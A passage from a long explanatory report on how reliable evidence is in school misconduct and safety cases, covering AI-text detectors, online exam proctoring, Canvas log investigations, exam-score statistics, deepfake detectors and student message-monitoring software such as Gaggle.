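| AI refined the abstract | 64.4% | 37.6% | 80.1% | 48.5% |
| AI refined it with the article at hand | 80.1% | 45.4% | 82.1% | 51.2% |
| AI wrote a new abstract | 97.4% | 84.3% | 97.3% | 85.1% |

Detectors flagged 9% to 15% of the recent originals. These flags are not confirmed false positives, because scientists in 2023 to 2025 could use AI to write their abstracts and nobody recorded who did. Pangram flagged 26.6% of the recent theology abstracts but only 2.1% of those in chemistry. Karr and colleagues take this to mean that detectors treat the fields unevenly, but the older abstracts in their study point to another explanation. If Pangram mistook theological prose for machine writing at that rate, it should have flagged about 20 of the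 74 theology abstracts from 2013 to 2015, and it flagged none. More AI use among recent theology authors would explain both results. So might a change in how people write, now that they read so much chatbot prose.

Karr and colleagues call the changes to the refined abstracts "light" and treat them as a stand-in for the help that university guidelines allow. But besides correcting grammar, the AI model had to make the prose sound more human and change at least something. The flag rate of 38% to 80% therefore applies to AI rewriting, and a student who only fixed commas and verb endings would probably run a much lower risk. Turnitin reports that in most of its tests, ordinary corrections by Grammarly, a popular grammar checker, did not lead to flags. But it expects its detector to flag text from Grammarly's generative features, which can draft and paraphrase. Students may not notice when they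 have switched from one kind of feature to the other.

Flag rates rise with the share of the work done by AI. But a flag on an individual essay is little help in telling whether AI rewrote the student's own draft or wrote the whole essay, because both are likely to be flagged. GPTZero defines its "AI" label to include human text that an AI has rewritten. By that definition, a flag on a rewritten draft is correct even if the course allows AI rewriting.

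### What an accurate detector can settle

Defenders of the technology have a strong case on accuracy. In an interview with the Chicago Booth Review, Jabarian said the leading detectors are "actually working super well". The measurements support this for unedited human prose of reasonable length, and the admissions officers did much worse than the detectors. A flag from one of these tools is a better reason for an instructor to suspect somebody than a hunch about the style.

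Much of the evidence against detectors is weaker than it seems. The ABA Journal quotes lawyers who say that detectors flag polished writing, and that autistic students are especially at risk because their teachers have trained them to write plainly. Some of these lawyers represent accused students, so they see the cases where something may have gone wrong and not the many essays that were never flagged. Their reports are a reason to measure error rates for autistic students, which the studies above did not do. One lawyer in the article asked ChatGPT about seven excerpts from his old writing, and it estimated at least a 30% chance of AI authorship for each. This is a good reason not to rely on casual questions to a chatbot, but it isn't evidence about purpose-built detectors.

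Critics have a stronger case when they question what a correct flag proves. In a 2026 survey by the Higher Education Policy Institute, a British think tank, which Do cites, 94% of undergraduates said they use generative AI for assessed work, while 12% said they put AI-generated text straight into their submissions. Most of these students' AI use therefore falls between writing without AI and submitting AI-written text, the two cases that detector tests usually compare, and courses differ on which of these uses they allow. Better detection of AI-generated wording would not show what kind of help a student had or whether the course allowed it.

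Some universities require more than an AI flag to prove misconduct. The University at Buffalo, which uses Turnitin, requires that misconduct be more likely than not, and told the ABA Journal that "instructors must have additional evidence that a student used AI in an unauthorized way". The instructor has to show both that the student used AI and that the use broke the rules.

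## Exam-monitoring software, activity logs and unusual scores

When students take exams at home, universities often monitor them with software instead of an invigilator. The software records the webcam, microphone and screen and flags unusual moments for an instructor to check. Some institutions have also looked for cheating in records kept for other purposes, such as a course website's activity logs or the marks of a whole class. These records can show that something unusual happened without showing why.

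The evidence on exam software below dates from the pandemic and its aftermath, so its figures do not measure the accuracy of today's products.

### How the software scores a student

Proctorio, a browser extension, gives each exam recording a suspicion level from 0 to 100. *On the Efficacy of Online Proctoring using Proctorio*, by Bergmans, Bouali and colleagues, describes how this worked when they tested it. The software tracked events such as leaving the exam window, copying and pasting, loud sound, head and eye movement, or a second face in view, and the instructor set the weight of each. It also counted "abnormalities", or departures from the group's average behaviour, for instance in typing, scrolling or the time a student took. By default, a level of 60 or more counted as high. Instructors could change the settings even after the exam, so the same recording could look harmless or suspicious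 depending on the weights they chose.

People differ from the average for many innocent reasons. In the same test, outside noise set off sound alerts, and students who worked out an answer on paper set off alerts for looking away. Face detection can fail in a dim room. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, reports that exam software consistently flags students with disabilities, especially disabilities that affect movement, but it gives no rates (EFF, 2021). Device crashes and dropped internet connections have also led to flags.

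Eindhoven University of Technology recommended that staff always review the recordings with the top 20% of suspicion levels. Because this rule ranks students against each other, a fifth of the recordings go to review even if nobody cheats.

### An exam with known cheaters

Bergmans and colleagues, at the University of Twente in the Netherlands, had 30 computer science students sit a mock exam under Proctorio. They asked six of them to cheat and five others to act nervously but answer honestly. Proctorio flagged none of the students, including the six cheaters. Under the default settings, the two highest suspicion levels, 51 and 49, belonged to honest students, and only one cheater ranked in the top fifth.

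Some cheaters looked up answers inside a virtual machine, a simulated second computer. Proctorio flagged the odd screen resolution this produced, but it flagged many honest students for the same reason. Others got help over voice calls, which set off no sound alert. The researchers then tried to tune the settings to expose each cheater, but no combination worked for three of the six.

Staff who reviewed the recordings without knowing which students had cheated caught one cheater and wrongly suspected one honest student. They found watching whole recordings so dull that they all switched to the moments Proctorio had highlighted. The webcams showed nothing below the students' chests, where a phone or notes could be.

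The experiment is better evidence of missed cheating than of a low false-positive rate. A system that flags 12% of honest students would flag none in a group of 24 about one time in 20. The evidence of missed cheating also comes from only six people, who had technical skills and could plan together. A Proctorio spokesman raised a similar objection in comments to Motherboard, pointing to three other studies with larger samples from several disciplines.

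Monitoring may also deter cheating it could not detect, and most of the Twente students expected it to. Bergmans and colleagues cite a study in which average exam scores fell by 10 to 20% after two online courses introduced webcam monitoring. Less cheating would explain the drop, although anxiety about the camera could account for some of it.

### The California bar exam

In October 2020, California held its bar exam, which law graduates must pass to practise, online for the first time, with 8,920 examinees by the State Bar of California's count. ExamSoft's software flagged more than a third of them, for reasons that included food, phones and "gazing off-screen", according to Bloomberg Law's *Third of California Online Bar Exams Cited for Possible Cheating* (2020). ABA Journal's *While many jurisdictions had few or no online bar exam testing violations* reports what happened to the flags.

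| Stage | Examinees | Share of online examinees |
|---|---|---|
| Took the exam online | 8,920 | 100% |
| Flagged for review | 3,190 | 35.8% |
| Received a violation notice | 432 | 4.8% |
| Violation affirmed by January 8, 2021 | 47 | 0.5% |

By that date, the bar had declined to affirm 376 of the 432 notices, and six were pending. If the 47 affirmed cases were the only real violations, the software's precision was about 1.5%, and it flagged 35% of the people who had broken no rule. The true precision may have been higher, because the bar required clear and convincing evidence, and some real violations probably left weaker evidence on video.

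One of the notices went to Reginald Dulaney, whose laptop had crashed during the first essay question. It accused him of using an electronic device. He had told the ABA Journal in October that he was calling the bar and ExamSoft for help, and the camera would have recorded a phone whether he was doing that or cheating.

New York investigated 13 of its 5,150 online examinees. The share of examinees sent notices in California was nearly 20 times as large, and it is hard to believe that its law graduates misbehaved that much more often. Greg Sarab, the head of the exam-software company Extegrity, suggested that some states had sent notices for harmless behaviour, such as a glance away from the screen, that others ignored.

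ExamSoft replied that it "never sets rules regarding what constitutes a violation" and that only the client makes the final decision. Other vendors also say that their flags are prompts for human review. The California bar says its staff checked the flagged videos before sending notices. If so, review removed most of the errors, because 86% of the flagged examinees never received a notice. But Erin Joyce, a lawyer for some of the accused, says the notices went out without human review. Flagging a third of examinees also leaves the client with thousands of videos to judge, and EFF objects that reviewers often lack the expertise, time or inclination to do so.

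### Robin Pocornie's complaint

A monitoring system can also fail before the exam starts. During the pandemic, Robin Pocornie, a master's student in bioinformatics at VU Amsterdam, had to pass Proctorio's webcam check to see her exam questions. The software sometimes could not detect her face. It occasionally ejected her from the exam with messages such as "face not found" and "room too dark", according to Erasmus Magazine's *Anti-cheating software could be racist, says human rights institute* (2022). Pocornie, who is Black, suspected that her skin colour was the cause. The university denied this, and Proctorio said an outside investigation had found nothing wrong with the software.

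In December 2022, the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights found it plausible that a university's anti-cheating webcam software had discriminated based on skin color, citing research that facial recognition generally performs worse on darker skin. NL Times' *Anti-cheating webcam software may have discriminated based on skin color* (2022) reports that this was the Institute's first such determination about an algorithm, and that the university then had to show that it had not discriminated.

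In its final ruling, on October 17, 2023, the Institute rejected her claim about the software. Erasmus Magazine's *Anti-cheating software did not discriminate against VU student after all* (2023) reports that the university showed other things had caused the login problems, including a poor internet connection and her glasses. The Institute did find that the university had discriminated against her by taking seven months to deal with her complaint. VU Amsterdam apologised and said it would review its complaints procedure.

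The ruling was not binding, and Bits of Freedom's *Monthly update on human rights tech november 2023* (2023) objects that the Institute looked only at Pocornie's case and did not examine whether the software discriminates in general. The digital-rights group had also disputed the university's statistical evidence, which one of the university's own professors wrote up. Neither one student's error messages nor a good explanation for them can show whether the software treats dark-skinned students fairly as a group. That would require comparing failure rates across many students with similar lighting and connections.

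### Dartmouth's Canvas logs

In 2021, Dartmouth's Geisel School of Medicine looked for cheating in the logs of Canvas, the website that holds its course material. EFF reports that after one confirmed case of misconduct, administrators searched a full year of logs for signs that students had opened course files during closed-book exams. The school already required software that locked down students' devices during remote exams, and it did not tell students that it would also check Canvas.

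Students said the school investigated about 40 of them. It charged 17 in March, soon dropped seven of the cases, and sanctioned the other ten students in April. Valley News' *Dartmouth Drops Cheating Charges Against Medical Students* (2021) reports that a committee recommended expelling three, while the rest faced penalties such as suspension, failed courses or a repeated year.

Canvas can record activity when nobody is using it. A phone or tablet that a student once used to study may stay logged in and keep contacting the site from a bag or another room. EFF examined some of the logs and found requests made in the same second that a student was typing an exam answer. Most of the files had little to do with the exam. Canvas's own documentation warned against using the data "in isolation for auditing or other high-stakes analysis". The New York Times also found in its own software review that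 idle devices could generate such records (*Dartmouth medical school drops online cheating cases against students*, 2021). Administrators had accepted this explanation in one of the cases they dropped, saying that "automated Canvas processes are likely to have created the data", according to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals.

Searching a whole year of logs also made an incriminating coincidence more likely, just as a student's risk of a false flag grows with each essay.

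Students had less than 48 hours to respond to the charges, and some had two minutes to speak at an online hearing. The Foundation for Individual Rights in Education (FIRE), a free-speech group, says in *Dartmouth drops cheating charges against med students, apologizes for flawed investigation* that the school withheld the full logs, which would have shown how each device behaved over time and might have separated background activity from cheating. The dean, Duane Compton, said in April that the methods were fair and that the accused students had received all the data behind the charges.

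On June 9, Compton dismissed every remaining charge and apologised, citing new information from the company that provides Canvas. The dismissal does not prove that nobody cheated, and a Dartmouth spokeswoman had said that several students admitted the conduct. But some of the accused said administrators had promised leniency to students who confessed, even if they were innocent. Compton denied this. If the students were right, the admissions are also weak evidence. According to EFF, the students whose cases ended early were those who had technical experts to help them.

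Dartmouth had treated unusual log activity as proof of its most suspicious explanation. EFF reports that James Madison University did something similar in 2020, when it lowered the grades of students whom Canvas logs had marked as "inactive" during an exam. Logs can still be a reasonable place to start. Camilla Roberts, an academic-integrity official cited in Times Higher Education's *Universities overreacting to online cheating, experts warn*, considers Canvas data useful for identifying possible cheating. An investigator then has to ask what else could have produced the same log entries, and which other records could help distinguish between the possible causes.

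### What exam scores can show

A dispute at Brown University in 2026 raised the same problem with exam scores. Roberto Serrano, an economics professor, gave 86 students a take-home midterm to complete without books or other help. The average was 96 out of 100, although earlier midterms, which he considers easier, had averaged 65 to 80. He then announced a supervised final and said he would void the midterm if the two grade distributions did not roughly match. Eighteen students dropped the course and nine skipped the final. The other 59 averaged 48.8 on the final, compared with 95.7 on the midterm.

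Serrano concluded that at least 50 students had used AI on the midterm. In *An Ivy League professor suspected AI cheating*, Svrluga (2026) quotes him as saying it is "basically impossible" to find another explanation. Others offered different explanations: students had more time and less stress at home, the final was harder, the class had changed, and very high scores tend to be followed by more ordinary ones.

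Topaz and Bahl (2026), in *What exam scores can and cannot prove about unauthorized AI assistance*, test these explanations by working out what each predicts for individual students. In their model, a student's midterm score M and final score F are

$$M = \theta + B + \varepsilon_1, \qquad F = \theta - D - A + \varepsilon_2$$

Here θ is the student's command of the material, B the benefit of working at home, D the extra difficulty of the final, A the effect of anxiety, and each ε is luck on the day. Scores cannot go below 0 or above 100. Since B, D and A are the same for everyone, they can lower the class average, but students who did better on the midterm should still tend to do better on the final.

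How strong that tendency should be depends on how much students differ in proficiency (a standard deviation of σ) and how much luck matters (τ). Before the limits at 0 and 100 take effect, the correlation between the two exams is

$$\rho = \frac{\sigma^2}{\sigma^2 + \tau^2}$$

The researchers assumed that σ was 12 points and τ was 7, then varied both. The initial values give 0.75, but the cap at 100 and the loss of 27 students reduce this to about 0.59 in simulated classes.

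In Serrano's class, the correlation was 0.06. The changes in score ranged from a gain of 4 points to a loss of 100 and were about twice as spread out as the model predicts. When Topaz and Bahl randomly shuffled the final scores among the students, about 65% of the shuffles gave a correlation at least as far from zero as the real one. This test would usually miss a weak link between the exams, but more than nine times in ten it would detect one as strong as the innocent explanations predict.

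The researchers then tested those explanations under the most favorable assumptions, including a drop of whatever size would reproduce both class averages. Simulated classes still matched the real one only if exam scores depended mostly on luck. When the researchers let students' proficiency rise or fall by very different amounts, at most 2 in 300 simulated classes matched.

However, such scores could also arise without cheating if the final tested quite different knowledge from the midterm, because the two results would then be unrelated. In simulations where the exams had nothing in common, 41% of classes were at least as extreme as Serrano's. Topaz and Bahl know of no public report that the final covered different material, and Serrano wrote both exams for the same course.

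Many students had also proved one result by the same roundabout argument that ChatGPT gave, and some study partners had submitted nearly identical answers with the same errors. Together with the scores, this makes widespread outside help by far the most likely explanation for the class as a whole. The scores do not distinguish AI use from copying among friends, since either could remove the correlation between students' two scores.

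They also don't support Serrano's count of 50. Topaz and Bahl's best-fitting blend of related and unrelated score pairs puts 96.5% of its weight on unrelated pairs. Readers could easily mistake this weight for the share of cheaters. In simulated classes without cheating, that weight averaged between 16% and 85%, depending on how the researchers built the class.

Two exam scores prove even less about an individual student. Someone who worked alone on the midterm may have had a bad day at the final, and someone who cheated may have done well on both. Serrano voided the midterm for everyone and gave the final more weight, which only required evidence that the midterm was a poor measure. Brown's academic code committee insisted on individual evidence for misconduct cases, and Topaz and Bahl agree that the scores alone cannot justify sanctioning any student.

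## Tools that judge whether a recording or image is fake

A video or voice recording can be the main evidence against someone, and AI can now produce a convincing fake of either. A school that doubts a file can run it through a detector for synthetic media. If the detector flags a genuine file, the school may dismiss good evidence or accuse whoever supplied the file of forging it. If it misses a fake, the school may punish someone for something they never said.

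### How the detectors work

Some fakes have visible or audible faults, such as merged fingers, backwards lettering or lips that don't quite match the sound. Most detectors look for subtler traces. Keuper and Keuper (2025), in *Deepfakes*, describe methods that split an image into frequencies, from broad shapes down to pixel-level texture. Older image generators enlarge a small picture in steps, which leaves regular patterns in the finest detail. Other detectors use an AI model to rebuild the image, then measure how much it changed. Such models tend to reproduce machine-made images more closely than photographs, so a small change makes a flag more likely.

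Many current detectors are trained classifiers, like the better detectors of AI-written text. Developers often use a large vision model to turn each picture into a list of numbers, then train a small classifier on those numbers to separate real images from generated ones. Audio classifiers are trained in a similar way on features of the sound wave. A video detector may score separate frames and average the results, or look for unnatural changes from one frame to the next.

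### Provenance data and watermarks

Provenance data is a record of where a file came from and what has happened to it since. The simplest kind is the metadata that a phone attaches to a photo, such as the phone's model and the exposure time. People can copy or forge this metadata, and editing software can write it too. In *LAION-Mobile*, von Stryk and Keuper (2026) collected about a million web images whose metadata named a smartphone maker, and their filters removed nearly 10% as apparent illustrations, screenshots, maps and other non-photographs.

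Content Credentials, a standard from an industry group called C2PA, are harder to forge. A camera or editing program attaches a digitally signed record of how it made or changed the file, and anyone can check whether the file still matches the record. A valid signature is good evidence of a file's history, but a camera could sign a photograph of a fake picture on a screen.

A watermark is a signal hidden in the pixels or the sound. Some AI generators add one to everything they produce. *Addressing Image Authenticity When Cameras Use Generative AI* (2026) mentions that cameras could also add one when they take a picture, so that software can detect and locate later tampering.

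Missing provenance data doesn't show whether a file is genuine or fake. Many cameras don't create a signed record, and taking a screenshot of a genuine file or sending it through a messaging app can remove one. A fake may have no watermark because its generator doesn't add one or because somebody removed it. Lin, Lin and colleagues (2025) warn in *Fit for Purpose?* that labelling schemes could also falsely reassure people that anything without a label is trustworthy.

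### Why a genuine file can look fake

By the time a clip reaches a school, students may have sent it through several apps. Each app may shrink and compress the file, which destroys fine detail and adds new patterns. *Fusion Under Component Failure* (2026) combined five image detectors and tested the combination on 2,000 images. It misjudged 106, including 66 genuine images that it flagged as fake. The misjudged images were more heavily compressed, with a median of 0.26 bytes per pixel compared with 0.36 for the rest.

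Compressing a genuine image can make a detector more likely to flag it as fake. *Must You See Fakes to Catch Fakes?* (2026) reports that saving real images as WebP, a common web format, raised their scores by roughly one standard deviation, while the scores of AI images hardly changed. A correction removed most of that shift, but it also lowered the scores of compressed AI images by about as much, which makes them easier to miss.

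Training can make the problem worse. Keuper and Keuper point out that the real images in standard collections are JPEG files, while the fakes are often uncompressed. A classifier may therefore learn to recognise the file format, and could then flag a genuine picture saved in an unusual format.

Heavy processing can also hide fakes. *Bridging the Gap Between Ideal and Real-world Evaluation* (2025) describes a test collection of 10,000 real and 10,000 AI images that were sent through eight platforms, including WhatsApp and Instagram, and separately scanned or photographed from paper and screens. Two specialised detectors caught fewer than 1% of the AI images among these processed files, according to *Simplicity Prevails* (2026). The best general-purpose vision model in that comparison was about 72% accurate.

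Detectors can also mistake ordinary phone photos for fakes. A modern phone combines several exposures into one picture, often using neural networks related to those in image generators, and AI in the camera can add detail that was not in the scene. Keuper and Keuper photographed the same scenes with an iPhone 13 mini in good and poor light, since poor light triggers more processing. A frequency-based detector classified all the well-lit photos as real but only half of the dark ones. Another detector did slightly better on the dark photos. The test used only a few dozen photos.

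A much larger test gives less support to this worry. Von Stryk and Keuper compared photos from phones that process them heavily with photos from phones that do no AI processing. Only two of 12 detectors flagged the heavily processed photos more often, and four flagged them less often. For ten of the 12, the false-positive rate differed by less than eight percentage points between dark and bright scenes. However, the collection contains almost no photos from phones released after 2020, so the results don't establish how detectors treat the pictures students take today.

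### How accuracy fell outside the laboratory

Research papers usually report a detector's AUC, the chance that it gives a randomly chosen fake a higher score than a randomly chosen genuine file. An AUC of 1 is perfect, and 0.5 is no better than guessing. In their developers' own tests, many detectors have AUCs close to 1.

Chandra, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Deepfake-Eval-2024*, tested detectors on files that people had suspected were fake. They collected 45 hours of video, 56.5 hours of audio and 1,975 images from social media and from users of TrueMedia.org, a free checking service. Nine freely available detectors scored between 0.43 and 0.63 on this collection, compared with 0.87 to 1.00 on the data from their original papers.

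The table shows the free detector with the highest AUC for each kind of file, and the leading commercial one.

| Files | Detector | Genuine files flagged | Fakes missed | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Video | Free | 31% | 50% | 60% |
| Video | Commercial | about 21% | 23% | 78% |
| Audio | Free | 100% | 0% | 36% |
| Audio | Commercial | about 7% | 16% | 89% |
| Images | Free | 99% | 0.1% | 63% |
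| Images | Commercial | about 1% | 29% | 82% |

The paper does not print false-positive rates for the commercial detectors, but they follow from its other figures. If a test contains F fakes and G genuine files, and a detector has detection rate d and precision P, then

$$\text{false-positive rate} = \frac{d\,F\,(1-P)}{P\,G}$$

The commercial detector caught 71% of the 1,208 fake images, or about 858, and 99% of the images it flagged were fake. At that precision, it would have wrongly flagged about 9 of the 767 genuine images, or roughly 1%.

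Overall accuracy is a poor guide to these errors. The free image detector was right 63% of the time only because it labeled nearly every image fake and most of them were fake. The commercial image detector rarely flagged a genuine picture, so its flags deserved some weight, but its "real" results deserved much less because it missed more than a quarter of the fakes. The commercial video detector flagged about one in five genuine videos.

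These files were harder to judge than average, since users often uploaded ones they could not judge themselves. The audio results may be too favourable, because the team used commercial detectors to help label some recordings. When the team leader rechecked a sample of the labels, the leader and the original labeller disagreed, with one choosing real and the other fake, in at most 2.1% of cases. But the labellers could search for the original source and read fact-checks, while the software had only the file.

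Retraining the free detectors on part of the collection lowered the false-positive rate of the audio detector in the table from 100% to 12%, and that of the video detector from 31% to 17%.

### Tests from 2025 and 2026

Lin and colleagues tested detectors on 232 political images and 173 political videos, including genuine images that people had wrongly called deepfakes. The best academic and government detectors reached an AUC of about 0.75 for images and 0.74 for videos. Paid products generally did better than free ones but also had difficulty, especially with video.

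Newly trained image detectors can do far better. In the *NTIRE 2026 Challenge on Robust AI-Generated Image Detection in the Wild* (Gushchin, Abud and colleagues, 2026), teams trained detectors that were tested partly on images from generators missing from the official training set. The winner's AUC was 0.997 on clean images and 0.972 on images the organisers had blurred, compressed or otherwise distorted. The organisers did not report false-positive rates, so it is unclear how many genuine photos such a detector would flag at a threshold a school might use.

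Von Stryk and Keuper ran 12 detectors on images from the same challenge. Eleven were published methods, which they used as released where possible, and the twelfth was their own variant of one of these. None had an AUC above 0.624. They then measured false positives on 9,115 real smartphone photos, setting each detector's threshold where its false positive and false negative rates on the challenge images were equal. Each detector flagged between 17% and 91% of the real photos.

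One detector, UnivFD, wrongly flagged 39.1% of the real photos. With a threshold fitted to fakes from an older kind of generator, it flagged only 0.2% of the same photos but caught essentially none of the newer fakes. The high rates partly reflect the choice of threshold, because a detector that is hardly better than guessing must have many false positives and miss many fakes when the two error rates are set equal. A stricter cut-off would help a school little, since no detector caught more than 13.5% of the fakes when false positives were limited to 5% of the challenge's real images.

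The results for video are similar. For *DF26*, Shykula, Yermakov and colleagues (2026) assembled 271 real clips of people speaking and 2,420 clips from seven recent video generators. They tested nine detectors trained on a 2019 collection of manipulated faces. With the threshold set to make the two error rates equal, the best detector would flag 36% of real clips as fake and miss 36% of fakes. For the worst, both rates were 56%.

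Outdated training explains much of this. Retraining the best detector on clips from one recent generator raised its AUC from 0.67 to 0.97 on clips from Grok Imagine and from 0.77 to 0.96 on clips from Google's Veo 3.1, although it had trained on neither. The detector did not improve on clips from Kling 3.0, and training on a different generator lowered the average result. A school therefore needs to know when a vendor last updated its detector and which generators the vendor tested. *LAION-Mobile* and *DF26* tested research detectors, so their error rates should not be attributed to commercial products.

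In *Eroding Trust in Real Speech*, Müller and Choong (2026) report that their own detector was right 94.5% of the time on a mix of genuine speech and fakes from 138 voice-generation systems. Accuracy fell to about 84% on fakes from two families of newer systems. They give no separate figure for how often the detector flagged genuine speech as fake.

People also make many mistakes, including on genuine files. In the same study, 1,768 volunteers recognised 64.1% of real recordings and called the rest fake. Volunteers in a similar 2021 study recognised 72.7%. The researchers interpret the drop as growing distrust of real speech, though the two studies used partly different recordings. In the video study by Shykula and colleagues, viewers called 24% of real clips fake and recognised only 52.6% of the AI clips. They saw five seconds of each clip without sound, which is less than a school would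 usually have.

### The cheerleading video in Bucks County

In March 2021, prosecutors in Bucks County, Pennsylvania, accused Raffaela Spone of sending fake photos and videos of her daughter's cheerleading rivals to the girls' coaches, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *A Bucks County woman created ‘deepfake’ videos to harass rivals* (2021). One video showed a teenage girl vaping, and PhillyVoice reports that she faced discipline over the apparent vaping. The prosecutors' claim made international news.

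Two months later, they backed away from that claim in court. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2022) reports that the district attorney, Matt Weintraub, said police could not confirm that anyone had falsified the video. At Spone's trial in March 2022, prosecutors offered no evidence of alteration, and it became clear that the images were real. The jury still convicted her of harassment for the messages she had sent. According to Gizmodo, she received three years' probation, appealed, and sued Weintraub and the police for defamation.

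The deepfake claim came from a police officer, and Futurism blames poor investigative work. It is unclear whether the officer used detection software, so the case is not evidence of a detector's false positive. But the mistake had the same effect as one, because authorities treated genuine footage as a forgery and publicly accused its sender of faking it.

### The Pikesville recording

On January 17, 2024, a recording began to spread online in which Eric Eiswert, the principal of Pikesville High School in Maryland, seemed to make racist and antisemitic remarks. Education Week (2024) reports that the school community was divided over whether the recording was real. Many people believed it, and Eiswert temporarily lost his post while the district investigated, according to Good Morning America (2024).

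The investigation took three months. CBS News reports that a forensic analyst contracted by the FBI found traces of AI-generated content, along with background noise that a person had added to make the clip more realistic. A second expert, at the University of California, Berkeley, also concluded that somebody had manipulated the clip. Technical analysis helped expose the fake, but accounts of these findings credit the experts and don't name their software. The copied voice first persuaded people, and no detector is known to have judged the recording genuine.

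Added noise can make a fake harder to detect. In tests by Chandra and colleagues, retrained audio detectors were about eight percentage points less accurate on clips with background noise. They missed many more fakes when there was music in the background.

Police also had evidence from outside the recording. They found that Dazhon Darien, the school's athletic director, had used the school network to search for OpenAI tools, and they linked him to paid OpenAI accounts. They charged him in April 2024. He later entered a plea, and a judge sentenced him to four months in jail, according to *‘Life will never be the same’*, a news story on the website of the police union FOP Lodge 4.

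## Software that scans students' messages for threats and self-harm

Message monitoring covers what students write, search for and store on school accounts, including chats, diaries and unfinished drafts. Demand has been high in the United States since the pandemic, when nearly every child received a school laptop or tablet. *‘Why does my boyfriend hit me?’* (Bryan and Lurye, 2025), an investigation by The Seattle Times and the Associated Press, reports that about 1,500 school districts use a product called Gaggle to monitor some 6 million students. Competing products include GoGuardian, Securly and Lightspeed Alert.

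### How an alert reaches a school

Gaggle scans school laptops 24 hours a day, at home as well as in class. It also scans a student's own device whenever the student logs in to a school account on it, so refusing the laptop doesn't end the monitoring. *Public Schools' Eye of Sauron* (Dunn, 2026) describes a district in Marana, Arizona, where students may decline a school Chromebook but must still open a Google account that the school manages. The district uses Gaggle, GoGuardian and Securly.

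The software looks for particular words and uses machine learning, in which a program learns from examples what worrying text looks like. Lawrence Journal-World's *School district replaces Gaggle with new monitoring software* (2025) lists "suicide," "self-harm," "bomb" and "gun" among the words Gaggle looked for in Lawrence, Kansas. Gaggle also scanned pictures, videos, attachments and links. A filter that used only keywords would flag any history essay that mentioned a gun. Machine learning can take the surrounding words into account, but outsiders can't check how well it does so because the companies don't publish their rates of false alerts.

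When Gaggle's software flags something, it sends a screenshot to reviewers who work for the company. If they think the matter could be serious, Gaggle alerts the school. If they see imminent danger, they phone a school official, and in rare cases where nobody answers, Gaggle may ask the police to check on the student.

Alerts often arrive late at night on the phones of the school's emergency contacts. For the first 72 hours, anyone with the link can open the screenshot without logging in, which Gaggle says allows a quick response. Someone who opens it at midnight can't easily ask an English teacher whether the words come from an assignment.

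### Jokes, homework and deleted drafts

When Bryan and Lurye asked the school district in Vancouver, Washington, for records about its monitoring, the district unintentionally gave them access to almost 3,500 unredacted student documents. These helped them learn what sets off the alerts. Many of the alerts were serious, but others were false alarms, including one about an essay on the importance of consent and another about a goofy chat between friends. Bryn Foster, a student, had to see the principal because she wrote a short story with a mildly violent scene. She told the reporters she was glad the school took safety seriously, but found the monitoring "a bit much".

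Each of these texts contained something that a student in real trouble might also write. They were harmless because of the assignment, the genre or the friendship, and a screenshot may show little of that context. *Schools are using AI to spy on students* (Lurye, 2025) reports that in Lawrence, Gaggle flagged Natasha Torkzaban for editing a friend's college essay that contained the words "mental health."

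Photographs cause similar mistakes. Gaggle flagged pictures from a Lawrence photography class as nudity, and the school called students to the principal's office. By then the system had automatically deleted the pictures from their Google Drives. Some students used copies on their own devices to show that the alert was a false alarm. A student without a copy would have had to dispute the flag without the picture. The district later adjusted the settings to reduce such errors.

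Monitoring can also capture words a student decided not to send. At a Florida school trying out Lightspeed Alert, two students typed something threatening about a teacher on a school computer and then deleted it. Staff took them away about five minutes later, according to another student who interviewed the teacher for the school newspaper.

In Marana, a high-school student known in court papers as N.M. was at home one morning when he asked his mother about a bad grade, and she suggested that he talk to his teacher. He began an email on his school Chromebook, typing and deleting several jokes. In the last one, which he read aloud to her, he demanded a better grade "OR I SHOOT UP DA SKOOL." He never sent the email. Arizona Agenda, a local news outlet, reports that Gaggle monitors keystrokes on the district's Chromebooks, so a deleted sentence can still produce an alert.

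According to the complaint described by the Star-Telegram, the principal and a school police officer phoned the student's mother within an hour of his closing the laptop. Calling her was reasonable, since nobody at the school could yet know what his words meant. She had heard the joke as he wrote it, and she explained it to them. The school suspended him anyway, although he had no disciplinary record.

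### What the districts' figures measure

Figures from four school districts give some idea of how often alerts occur. Lurye reports the figures for Lawrence and Polk County, and Bryan and Lurye report those for Vancouver and Owasso.

| District | Period | Number | What else is known |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lawrence, Kansas | 10 months | More than 1,200 alerts | Officials judged almost two-thirds "nonissues"; over 200 came from homework |
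| Vancouver, Washington | October 2023 to October 2024 | Nearly 2,200 students with an alert | About 10% of enrolment |
| Polk County, Florida | 4 years | Nearly 500 alerts | 72 cases of involuntary hospitalisation |
| Owasso, Oklahoma | 2023–24 school year | Close to 1,000 alerts | 281 for suicide, 168 for harassment |

The Lawrence figures come from AP's analysis of data it obtained through a public-records request. A "nonissue" was an alert that school officials looked into and decided was no cause for concern. Roughly 800 alerts were nonissues and 400 were not, so the precision was a little over one-third by the district's own judgement.

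That judgement could be wrong in either direction. A distressed student may tell a counsellor that a poem was only a poem, and the counsellor may believe it. The remaining third were not all emergencies, because an alert can concern a real but minor problem. And if Gaggle followed its usual procedure, its reviewers had already discarded some of the software's flags, so the figure reflects the combined performance of the software and the reviewers.

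Staff in Lawrence found that two out of three Gaggle alerts led nowhere, but this is not the software's false-positive rate, which is the share of innocent emails, searches and files that caused an alert. Calculating that rate requires knowing how many innocent items the software scanned. If there were five million, for example, 800 false alerts would be a false-positive rate of 0.016%, and the company could correctly say that more than 99.9% of innocent items caused no alert. Neither figure measures how many students in danger the software missed.

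Vancouver's figure counts the students affected by the monitoring, so it doesn't show how many alerts were correct. At the Vancouver School of Arts and Academics, which Bryn Foster attended, about one student in four had communications that set off an alert. Bryan and Lurye don't explain the higher share, but students at an arts school may write more stories and poems about dark subjects.

The 72 hospitalisations in Polk County, about one for every seven alerts, came under the Baker Act, a Florida law that lets authorities require a mental-health evaluation of someone who poses a risk to themselves or others. The public figures don't separate evaluations that may have saved a life from those that may have taken a child to hospital over a misunderstanding. Sam Boyd, a lawyer at the Southern Poverty Law Center, told AP that many children remember an involuntary examination as "really traumatic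 and damaging".

The Polk ratio also shouldn't be applied to other districts. Polk had about one alert a year for every 800 of its more than 100,000 students, while one in ten Vancouver students had an alert within a year. The Polk figure covers alerts that reached the district's school safety programme, which may have received only the more serious ones.

### The arrest of a 13-year-old in Tennessee

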